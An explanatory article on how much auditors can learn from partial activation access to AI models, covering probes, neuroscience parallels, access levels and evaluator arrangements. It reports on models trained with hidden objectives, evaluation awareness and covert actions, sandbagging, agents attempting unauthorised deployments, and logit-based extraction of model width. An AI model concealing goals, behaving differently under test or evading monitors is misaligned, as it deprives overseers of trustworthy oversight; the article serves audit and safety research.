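# How much can be learned about an AI system's computation from partial activation access

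## What it means to see part of a model's computation

Partial activation access is permission to read some, but not all, of the numbers an AI model computes while producing an answer. It usually excludes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model processes every input. An outside auditor may get partial access when a developer will not grant full access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes it as grey-box access, which falls between querying a model and having full access to its internals. How much the auditor can learn about the model's computation is partly a statistical question. Neuroscientists have studied a similar question for decades because they also record a small sample of a large system.

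In a hypothetical audit, a developer has a language model with 64 layers, each 8,192 units wide, and lets an auditor read 820 of those units, drawn at random, in four of the layers. The auditor can read them only at the last token of each prompt. The auditor may choose any 2,000 prompts but may not alter anything inside the model while it runs. Which conclusions about the model do those readings support?

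### What there is to record

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer's attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and its feed-forward part then processes the vector at that position alone. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector after any layer is the sum of all the contributions up to that point, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) defines it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) treats it as a shared representation that every part of the model reads from and writes to.

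A unit is one coordinate of this vector, and its activation is its value while the model processes a given input. A unit corresponds to a single neuron in a brain recording. After the last layer, one more map turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities of the next token. The first token of the model's reply comes from the vector at the last prompt token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so this is the only prompt position whose vector can draw on the whole prompt. That makes it a sensible choice if an auditor can read only one position.

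The recordings form a matrix with P rows and Q columns, one row per input and one column per recorded unit. In the example audit, P is 2,000 and Q is 3,280 (820 units in each of four layers), which makes about 6.6 million numbers. Coverage, the fraction of units that the auditor records, is 10% within each readable layer. Across all 64 layers, the model has 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 residual-stream units at that one token position, and the auditor records 0.6% of them.

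The usual tool for getting something out of such a matrix is a linear decoder, also known as a linear probe. It multiplies each recorded activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Q x_Q

The auditor labels each prompt, for example by whether it contains a false statement, then fits the decoder's weights on some of the prompts and tests the decoder on the rest. Testing on fresh prompts is essential because, with 3,280 weights and at most 2,000 prompts, the decoder can fit almost any labelling of its training prompts perfectly, even a random one. When activations come from many token positions, the decoder can average its score over them, as the simplest baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does.

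### How access can fall short

The most obvious limit is on which units can be seen, and how they are chosen matters as well as how many there are. Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022), in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, simulated avalanches of activity on a grid of 128 by 128 sites and then analysed only some of the sites. When they sampled sites at random, the distribution of avalanche sizes kept roughly its true shape. When they sampled a compact window of neighbouring sites, the distribution had peaks that the full system does not have. A developer that shares only one complete layer is providing something closer to a window. The random draw in the example audit is the more favourable case, at least within each layer.

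A developer may also withhold whole layers, and which layers matter depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access to the layer nearest the output gave almost all the benefit for catching lies by language models. The layer nearest the input also helped when they tried to catch a developer passing off a false response from a small classifier. Withheld token positions are easier to overlook. A 500-token prompt produces 500 residual vectors per layer, and if the model computes something at the fortieth token without passing it on, the vectors at the last token will not contain it. The developer may also limit the inputs to a fixed list or a fixed number, which hides any activity that no permitted prompt triggers.

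Some restrictions reduce the detail in the activations instead of hiding some of them. For example, a developer can release projections, each a weighted sum of many units, in place of single units. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) used random projections for the narrower purpose of letting a customer check that a provider runs the model it advertises. The provider sends the projections, which are compact, and the customer compares them with the activations of a trusted copy. Two output tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, that a provider had rounded the model to 4-bit numbers. This check requires a copy of the model, so an auditor without the weights would have to interpret the projections alone. A developer can also round the activations to a few digits before releasing them, which saves space but erases small differences between inputs.

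Finally, the auditor may be allowed to read activations but not intervene on them. An intervention sets an activation to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note by an interpretability researcher, lists easy interventions among the main advantages of studying models instead of brains. The example audit doesn't allow interventions, and this limits one kind of conclusion more than all the missing units do.

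### Decoding, geometry and mechanism

An auditor might want any of three things from the recordings, and the evidence for one does not serve for another.

Decoding a property means predicting it from the activations, such as whether the prompt contains a false statement or whether the model's next answer will be a lie. Auditors test this by measuring the prediction's accuracy on new inputs. If they can decode a property from 10% of a layer's units, it can also be decoded from the whole layer, which includes those units. A failure is weaker evidence about the whole layer, because the property may be decodable from the units the auditors didn't see.

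The geometry of the activity is how it is arranged across inputs, for instance how many independent directions it varies in, or which prompts produce similar patterns. An auditor can describe it without labels, but has to infer the geometry of the whole layer from a sample. Levina and colleagues warn that such estimates can be systematically off, and that a longer recording makes them more stable but doesn't correct the error.

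Establishing a model's mechanism means showing which internal quantities the model uses to produce its output and how those quantities affect it. Accurate decoding is not enough, because a probe measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out. Recording more activations does not always identify the mechanism either, since different mechanisms can produce the same recordings.

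In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers on a single arithmetic task and found that decoding succeeds but suggests the wrong mechanism. Each transformer had ten layers, each 384 units wide. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model must name the digit at position D when N is written in base B. The textbook formula is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, which means dividing N by B^D, dropping the fraction, and taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, N/B^D is 255/16 ≈ 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder when 15 is divided by 16 is 15. Three separately trained models got 99.83% of unseen cases right.

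Darade and Thorat used linear decoders to look for the results of the formula's intermediate steps. At the token that holds D, a decoder recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 (R² is the share of the variation that the decoder accounts for). A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.50 for the quotient. An auditor who relied only on these results would report that the model computes the quotient at the D token and passes it to the positions where the answer forms.

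Darade and Thorat then tested that route. While the model worked on one prompt, they replaced only what the answer positions read from the D token, using what the same token supplies in a second prompt. If the quotient travels along this route, a second prompt with a different N or a different B should change the answer, but the model kept its original answer every time. When the second prompt differed only in D, the model switched to the second prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. So the answer positions take D from this route and don't use the quotient, even though it can be decoded at the D token. Decoders had also done well on the same networks before any training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards, which suggests that much of the decodability came from the architecture and the data.

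The finding is narrow because Darade and Thorat did not analyze what happens at the answer positions, where N, B and D come together, and the model may do something like the formula there. But they could read every unit in every layer at every position they cared about, far more than the example auditor can, and reading activations alone still suggested the wrong explanation.

### Brain recording as the closest precedent

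Neuroscientists pursue the same three aims under tighter limits. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, asked what anyone can infer about a neural circuit "while measuring only an infinitesimal fraction of behaviorally relevant neurons". The number of neurons that researchers could record at once was doubling about every 7.4 years. Gao and Ganguli estimated that, at that pace, it would be more than a century before researchers could record all of the million to billion neurons in a typical mammalian circuit that controls complex behaviour. They concluded that the field needed a theory of how to analyse data from circuits it could only sample sparsely, and derived conditions under which recording a few neurons is enough.

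Recordings have grown since then. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 699 probe insertions in 139 mice. Software found 621,733 units in the signals, of which 75,708 were classed as well-isolated single neurons, or 108 per probe. In humans, recordings still reach only hundreds of neurons out of billions, according to *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025). The obstacle is that a probe kills cells as it is inserted. Kaszás and colleagues call the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded the butcher number, which ranges from about 4 to 300 for rigid probes.

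This precedent is useful partly because of its mistakes. For decades, researchers could record only one or a few cells at a time, and they usually picked cells that responded strongly to whatever the experiment varied (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021, *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*). When one group later recorded from mice without this selection, only about 18% of neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to the striped patterns the mice were shown. Another group, using a wider range of images, found responses in up to 70%. An auditor who receives only a developer's most interpretable units could similarly overestimate how interpretable the whole layer is.

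In brains too, decoding still works well when many neurons are missing, but mechanism is harder to identify. *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* describes a method that rebuilds film clips from the activity of about 8,000 neurons. Dropping half of them lowered the match with the original film by about 10%, and dropping three quarters lowered it by about 25%. On mechanism, Meshulam and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers silenced a region that seemed to be engaged in a decision, and the animal's behaviour hardly changed.

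### Where the comparison breaks down

A neuron's response varies when the same stimulus is repeated. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* found that, among 154 neurons from anaesthetised cats, some responded to each showing of a film clip much as they did on average, while others varied a great deal between showings. A model has almost none of this variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes giving a large open model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off. This produced 80 different texts, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens. They differed after that because of rounding. The result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, which depends on how many requests the server is handling at that moment. With software that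 fixes the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The example audit reads activations before the model has produced any text, so its readings are subject to rounding error but not to diverging replies. An auditor therefore gains almost nothing by repeating a prompt many times to average out noise, as neuroscientists do with a stimulus. The auditor should use nearly all of the 2,000 prompts on different inputs, with a few repeats to check that the readings reproduce.

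The auditor also knows how much is missing. A transformer has a fixed number of layers of a fixed width, so the 0.6% in the example audit can be calculated, whereas a neuroscientist has to estimate the size of the circuit. The auditor can also choose the inputs freely, writing prompts on any subject and in pairs that differ by one word. By contrast, the mice in Meshulam and colleagues' study completed an average of 645 trials per session, all on one task.

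*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists several of these advantages, but for a researcher who can see every unit and weight and intervene freely. A researcher with partial access loses those abilities but can still choose inputs freely and work with almost no noise. Even full access does not guarantee understanding. Gao and Ganguli observed in 2015 that researchers knew every connection and unit of the artificial networks they had trained, but still lacked a meaningful understanding of how those networks worked.

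A neuroscientist decides where to place the probe, but an auditor gets data through software run by the developer, who may have something to lose. Goyal and colleagues name some legitimate reasons for restricting access, such as trade secrets and privacy. They also describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Neurons are missing from a brain recording mostly because of where the probe went and what it could detect, but a developer can choose which units to withhold, so an auditor cannot assume that the reason is innocent.

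## Deciding what level of access an audit needs

The auditor and the developer have to agree on what the auditor may see before the auditor can record anything. Their terms for levels of access come from software testing, where a tester may or may not have the program's code. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied these terms to AI and added some of their own in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

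### From black box to white box

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to the system and study its outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how much the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. Grey-box access is anything in between. Casper and colleagues' examples are access to input embeddings (the vectors that tokens become before the first layer), neuron activations and the probabilities of output tokens.

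Outside-the-box access is a separate term for information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results. A developer can share plenty of this information but no activations, or share activations but little of this information.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors with only black-box access face far too many possible inputs to test them all. They have to guess which prompts matter, and they can easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They also can't study the model separately from any filters around it. A developer that knows the test prompts can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

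The term "grey-box access" is too broad to specify what an auditor of activations will get. It covers the example audit, in which the auditor reads 3,280 numbers per prompt. It also covers access to every layer at every token of a 500-token prompt, which would give the auditor about 262 million numbers, some 80,000 times as many. A developer that returned only log-probabilities, the logarithms of the output tokens' probabilities, would also be giving grey-box access, though the auditor would get no activations and only some information about the last layer. The term even includes what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights.

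Their definition of grey-box access includes neuron activations, but under grey-box access their table of auditing techniques lists attacks guided by output probabilities and nothing that requires activations. They chose probabilities for the table because these are a common example. An auditor should therefore ask for specifics: which layers and units, who draws the sample, which token positions, how many prompts, how coarsely the developer rounds the values, and whether the auditor may intervene.

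### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but it doesn't specify what these involve. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels to fill this gap in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, with each level including everything in the one before.

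| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Activations | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including training checkpoints and versions without safety training; read its raw reasoning; turn safety filters on and off | None | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it on any data; change how it samples tokens; read log-probabilities and the filters' responses | None | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
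| AL3 | Read gradients and the raw scores behind the probabilities; fine-tune it with a training objective of the evaluator's own; inspect the filters directly | Full | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The levels also determine what information an evaluator receives. At AL1, for example, the evaluator learns which topics the developer excluded from training, and at AL3 the evaluator receives a detailed breakdown of the datasets. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a decision to deploy depends on the results.

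They describe AL2 as grey-box, and their general list of grey-box methods includes neuron activations, but the specification of AL2 leaves them out. A developer could therefore meet AL2 in full without releasing any activations. The example audit fits none of the levels because it provides activations, which AL2 does not include, but no fine-tuning, and it provides far fewer activations than AL3.

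Activations appear so late in the levels because the levels follow what developers have already done. Companies had let outsiders fine-tune models and read log-probabilities, so Charnock and colleagues count both as state of the art. In January 2026, they knew of no external evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. On this reading, the legal standard could rise once a few developers open their models further, even if no one amends the Code. Charnock and colleagues stress that the Code is open to interpretation, and that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance.

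Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, points out in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that under the Code, adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators includes activations, gradients and raw token scores "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues cite the Code's provisions against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, as grounds for providing activations to outsiders. External evaluators can therefore argue for access to activations, but the Code doesn't clearly entitle them to it.

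### What evaluators now get

In 2025, external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI gave external testers of GPT-5 secure access to early checkpoints, as it described in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The 2026 arrangements go further, though mostly by adding documents, internal models and time.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, non-public information about capabilities and monitoring, as well as access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons before answering). METR's summary of what the companies provided does not mention activations. METR used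 model tests, company information, a red-teaming exercise and public documents to conclude that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them highly robust. Information about a company's safeguards may be more useful than activations for auditing what agents could do inside that company.

The terms were weak in other ways. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, and METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

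Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The terms he reported don't mention activations. Equivalent access would include activations if the in-house teams use them, and Anthropic's researchers did read activations when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in set categories, including information about model architectures. An auditor under such terms might be allowed to study a layer but have to omit its width from the report.

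*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first assessment under high access, published in November, shows how much redaction can matter. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, but readers still have to rely on its judgement for much of the assessment, however much METR itself could see.

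In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse "model internals", which presumably include activations. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

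The other three have assignments closer to an audit, and the published terms do not name activations for any of them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's list for the first stage includes models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, and tools and compute for independent tests. METR will sample checkpoints and read records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. At least one of the models is internal-only, and Transluce may not publish results about it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't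 be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The same term would suit any audit of activations. For now, developers and evaluators settle such terms case by case. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see.

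### Whether activations make the difference

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared access levels in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal of getting high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training, even where those ratings are flawed. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

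The experiment is good evidence that the extra access helped, but it doesn't show which part of that access made the difference. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the results. An auditor who cites the experiment when asking for activations should expect the developer to reply that training data might have been enough.

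*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, covers more models. They trained 56 models to hide one of 14 behaviours each and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those in which other models wrote varied prompts for the model under investigation. So even full access to activations does not guarantee a better audit, because the auditor also has to make good use of what they show.

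*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool made of two language models. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other rebuilds the vector from the description. They are trained together to make the rebuilt vector match the original. Agents with this tool outperformed the baselines on a benchmark where they investigated a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, whereas the four-team experiment did not separate access to the model's internals from access to its training data.

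It would be hard to repeat that success with partial access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both halves of the tool as copies of the model under study, so either the developer has to build it or the auditor needs the weights. The tool also works on residual-stream vectors, but the example auditor has only a tenth of each vector in four layers. Its explanations may also be unreliable, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, and an outside auditor would need enough access to do the same.

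Activations from one layer may be nearly enough for a narrower question, such as whether a model is lying, as Goyal and colleagues found. Finding an unknown objective is harder than checking for a known kind of lie because the auditor has no labels to train a decoder on.

### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research bases its argument on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, more black-box tests will not reveal the problem. Some models write in their chains of thought that they may be in a test, and an evaluator can read this. Evaluation awareness is harder to detect when a model recognises a test without writing so.

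Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in its Mythos Preview model, using probes built from contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that translates activations into words. The estimated rate was 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model expressed in its reasoning. An evaluator with access only to the chain of thought would have missed most of what the activations suggested. The 6.5% may include false positives, because a probe can respond to some other feature of a prompt.

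To learn whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This required permission to edit reasoning text, which ordinary black-box access doesn't provide, but not access to activations. Anthropic intervened inside Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by suppressing directions associated with evaluation awareness, after which some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

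Apollo Research calls for external evaluators to get raw chains of thought, fine-tuning access and versions of a model with fewer safeguards. It also wants developers to provide activations by default when there is reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. If a developer suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo argues, external evaluators should be able to do the same through a steerable endpoint, an interface for adjusting internal directions while the model runs. More generally, it wants external evaluators to have equivalents of whatever in-house evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the external evaluators don't need them.

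This principle of parity is easier to apply than a fixed list because the developer has already done the same work and knows what access it required. But a developer that never examines activations would not have to give outsiders any access to them.

Apollo Research also argues that signals in activations are harder to hide through training than signals in outputs, but it gives no measurements to support this. It has an interest in wider access, just as developers have an interest in keeping access narrow. The problem with relying on text is better established. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace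 visible reasoning, which supports asking for activations in addition to the chain of thought.

The example audit would catch only some of this. Its auditor could write pairs of prompts, one resembling a test and one resembling real use, and train a decoder to tell them apart. But the readings stop at the last prompt token, so the auditor could not tell whether the model comes to suspect a test partway through a long task. Reading the same 820 units at later tokens would help more here than reading more units at the last prompt token.

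### What developers fear, and the replies

Developers worry most about losing the weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that governments and companies increasingly treat protecting the weights as a matter of national security. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that an evaluator who is given activations and gradients, but not the weights, could recover internal parameters and perhaps even the weights themselves.

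The example audit's activations take up far too little space to contain a copy of the model's weights. A common rule of thumb is that a transformer has 12 × layers × width² weights, which comes to about 52 billion for a model with 64 layers of width 8,192. At two bytes each, those weights take up 103 gigabytes, while the audit's 6.6 million activations take up 13 megabytes. The activations could still help someone imitate part of the model, or reveal something about how it works.

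Architecture is harder to protect because so few numbers describe it. Log-probabilities alone can reveal a model's width, and Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of secure computing, says that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. And an evaluator given a model without safeguards could misuse it, for instance to plan a cyberattack.

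Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already handle such risks. Companies give auditors temporary accounts, limit them to the information their role requires, log what they open, bind them with non-disclosure agreements and, where necessary, have them work in supervised rooms. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) adds that the safeguards should match the likely attacker, since an outside hacker and a careless evaluator call for different measures. These safeguards are a reasonable response to theft and misuse, but they do less to protect know-how, since evaluators can remember what they learn in a supervised room.

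Staff time is a more ordinary obstacle, because someone at the developer has to set up the safeguards, answer questions and supervise the work, and the people who could do this are often busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms to shorten negotiations. Once the software exists, an audit like the example would probably need little compute, because it takes only one pass through the model for each of 2,000 prompts. Most of the work is likely to be writing software that extracts the right units and satisfies a security team.

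Input/output tests can't show which internal quantities a model uses, but some developers have questioned whether access beyond inputs and outputs is useful at all. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, though *AuditBench* provides some support for it when the goal is to find hidden behaviours with today's tools.

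### Running the auditor's code beside the model

De facto white-box access tries to meet both sides' needs by running the auditor's analysis on the developer's machines, so the weights never leave. The auditor writes a program and sends it to the developer. When run, the program can read any activation and perhaps change some. A filter then checks the results and releases only what the two sides have agreed on, such as an accuracy score or a chart.

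*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that works much like this for models with public weights. Researchers write code that reads or alters activations, run it on shared machines and get back the values they asked to save. The service doesn't have to keep the weights secret, because anyone can download them. An interface to a closed model would also need to strictly control what it returns.

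In the example audit, remote execution would remove much of the coverage problem while releasing less data. The auditor could fit a decoder to all 8,192 units in each of the 64 layers and receive only the 64 accuracies, which contain about 80 bytes of information at three digits each. The current arrangement releases 13 megabytes of activations but covers only 0.6% of the units, so the auditor learns less about where in the model the property can be decoded.

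A cap on the volume of results also makes stealing the weights impractical. At one megabyte a day, copying all 103 gigabytes would take about 280 years. The cap doesn't protect the architecture, since a program could output the model's width in two bytes. To protect secrets of that kind, the developer has to inspect the results or hide the relevant details from the program.

Remote execution requires another run and another approval each time the auditor wants to test a new idea, whereas an auditor who has the raw activations can plot them, notice something odd and follow it up months later with a new method. The auditor also has to trust that the program ran on the right model and that the results are genuine. Proving this is a separate problem.

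The auditor needs privacy too, because a developer that can read the auditor's program and prompts can learn what the auditor is looking for and train the model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue for protecting both sides. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer meant to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably have to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. For now, working on-site is more practical, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken this approach.

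### Matching access to the question

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard for external evaluations, asks for enough technical access to assess the specific characteristics under evaluation. An auditor who follows that principle starts with the question the audit must answer and requests the least access needed to answer it. Developers can grant a narrow request more easily, and they have weaker security grounds for refusing it.

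| Audit question | Least access that could answer it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give harmful answers to a set of test prompts? | Black-box queries | Says little about other prompts |
| Does the model write that it suspects a test? | Queries plus raw chains of thought | Misses suspicions it doesn't write down |
| How likely is a particular short answer? | Log-probabilities | Says little about how the model arrives at it |
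| Does the model behave worse when its reasoning no longer mentions a test? | Permission to edit its reasoning | The model may still recognise the test |
| Does the model have abilities that safety training has suppressed? | Fine-tuning | A failure may mean that the fine-tuning was too weak |
| Can a decoder tell prompts with false statements from prompts without them? | Some activations, on prompts that the auditor chooses and labels | Failure doesn't rule out the units the auditor can't see |
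| In how many independent directions does a layer's activity vary? | A random sample of the layer's units, on many varied prompts | The answer holds only for prompts of that kind |
| Does the model recognise a test partway through a task without writing so? | Activations at the tokens the model generates | The decoder may respond to something else |
| Does the model use a particular internal quantity to produce its answer? | Interventions on activations | A change at one point may miss other routes |
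| Which training examples could have taught the model a hidden objective? | Training data | Finding a likely source doesn't prove that it was the cause |

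## What output probabilities reveal about the last layer

Many auditors can use a model only through its developer's API, the interface that gives outside software access to the model. The API returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. The model computes those probabilities from its last layer's activations by a simple formula, so they are also a partial recording of those activations. How much an auditor can learn from them depends mostly on how many the API returns.

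### From activations to scores

Let h be the final hidden vector, which is the residual stream after the last layer at the current token (most models rescale it first). It has d entries, where d is the model's width. The model also has a matrix W with one row of d weights for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying h by a token's row and adding up the results gives that token's score, or logit. For all tokens at once:

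z = Wh

A toy model with d = 2 has three tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For a hidden vector (h₁, h₂), the tokens' scores are h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The third score is the sum of the first two on every prompt, so the three scores vary in only two independent directions.

The same thing happens at full size. Suppose the model in the example audit, with d = 8,192, has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Let the score vectors from n prompts be the columns of a matrix Z, and the corresponding hidden vectors the columns of H. Then Z = WH. Because W has 8,192 columns, the rank of Z (the number of linearly independent columns) cannot exceed 8,192. As the auditor adds varied prompts, the rank climbs to 8,192 and stops, so the auditor learns the model's width without seeing any activations.

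This takes more score vectors than the model has dimensions. If the example audit collected one score vector for each of its 2,000 prompts, the rank could not exceed 2,000, and the auditor would learn only that the model is at least that wide.

Rounding errors obscure the rank of Z, so researchers look at its singular values, which measure how much the score vectors vary in each independent direction. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on six open models. In five of them, the singular values dropped sharply at a position within one of the true width. One of the five was LLaMA 65B, which is 8,192 wide, like the example model. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide but gave 757, because its final hidden vectors effectively occupy only 757 dimensions. A developer could also raise the count by adding dimensions filled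 with faint random noise, which is how Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

Full score vectors contain much more than the width. Suppose W has full column rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others. Then there are 8,192 tokens whose rows are linearly independent. Call the square matrix of those rows W_S and their scores z_S:

z_S = W_S h, so h = W_S⁻¹ z_S

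These 8,192 scores hold the same information as the 8,192 activations, in different coordinates. Any linear decoder on the activations, b + w·h, equals a linear decoder on the scores, b + v·z_S, where v = (W_S⁻¹)ᵀw. The auditor can find v without knowing W by fitting a decoder directly to the scores. With few prompts, the two fitted decoders may still perform differently, because the change of coordinates stretches some directions and shrinks others.

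Without W, the auditor can't recover the values of individual units. For any invertible matrix G, a model with hidden vectors Gh and output matrix WG⁻¹ would produce the same scores. Replacing h with Gh preserves the number of independent directions but can change every distance and angle, so most of the geometry is also ambiguous. Carlini and colleagues showed that it is possible in principle to narrow G down to rotations and reflections, which preserve distances, but they had no efficient way to do it.

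### What the softmax removes

APIs return probabilities, or their logarithms, instead of raw scores. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax removes only one number per prompt, the overall level of the scores. In the toy model, h = (1, 2) gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 and probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%. Scores of 11, 12 and 13 would give the same probabilities. We can still compute the differences between scores from the probabilities, because log pᵢ − log pₖ = zᵢ − zₖ. Here those differences are enough to find h. The third score minus the first is h₂ = 2, and the second minus the first is h₂ − h₁ = 1, so h₁ = 1.

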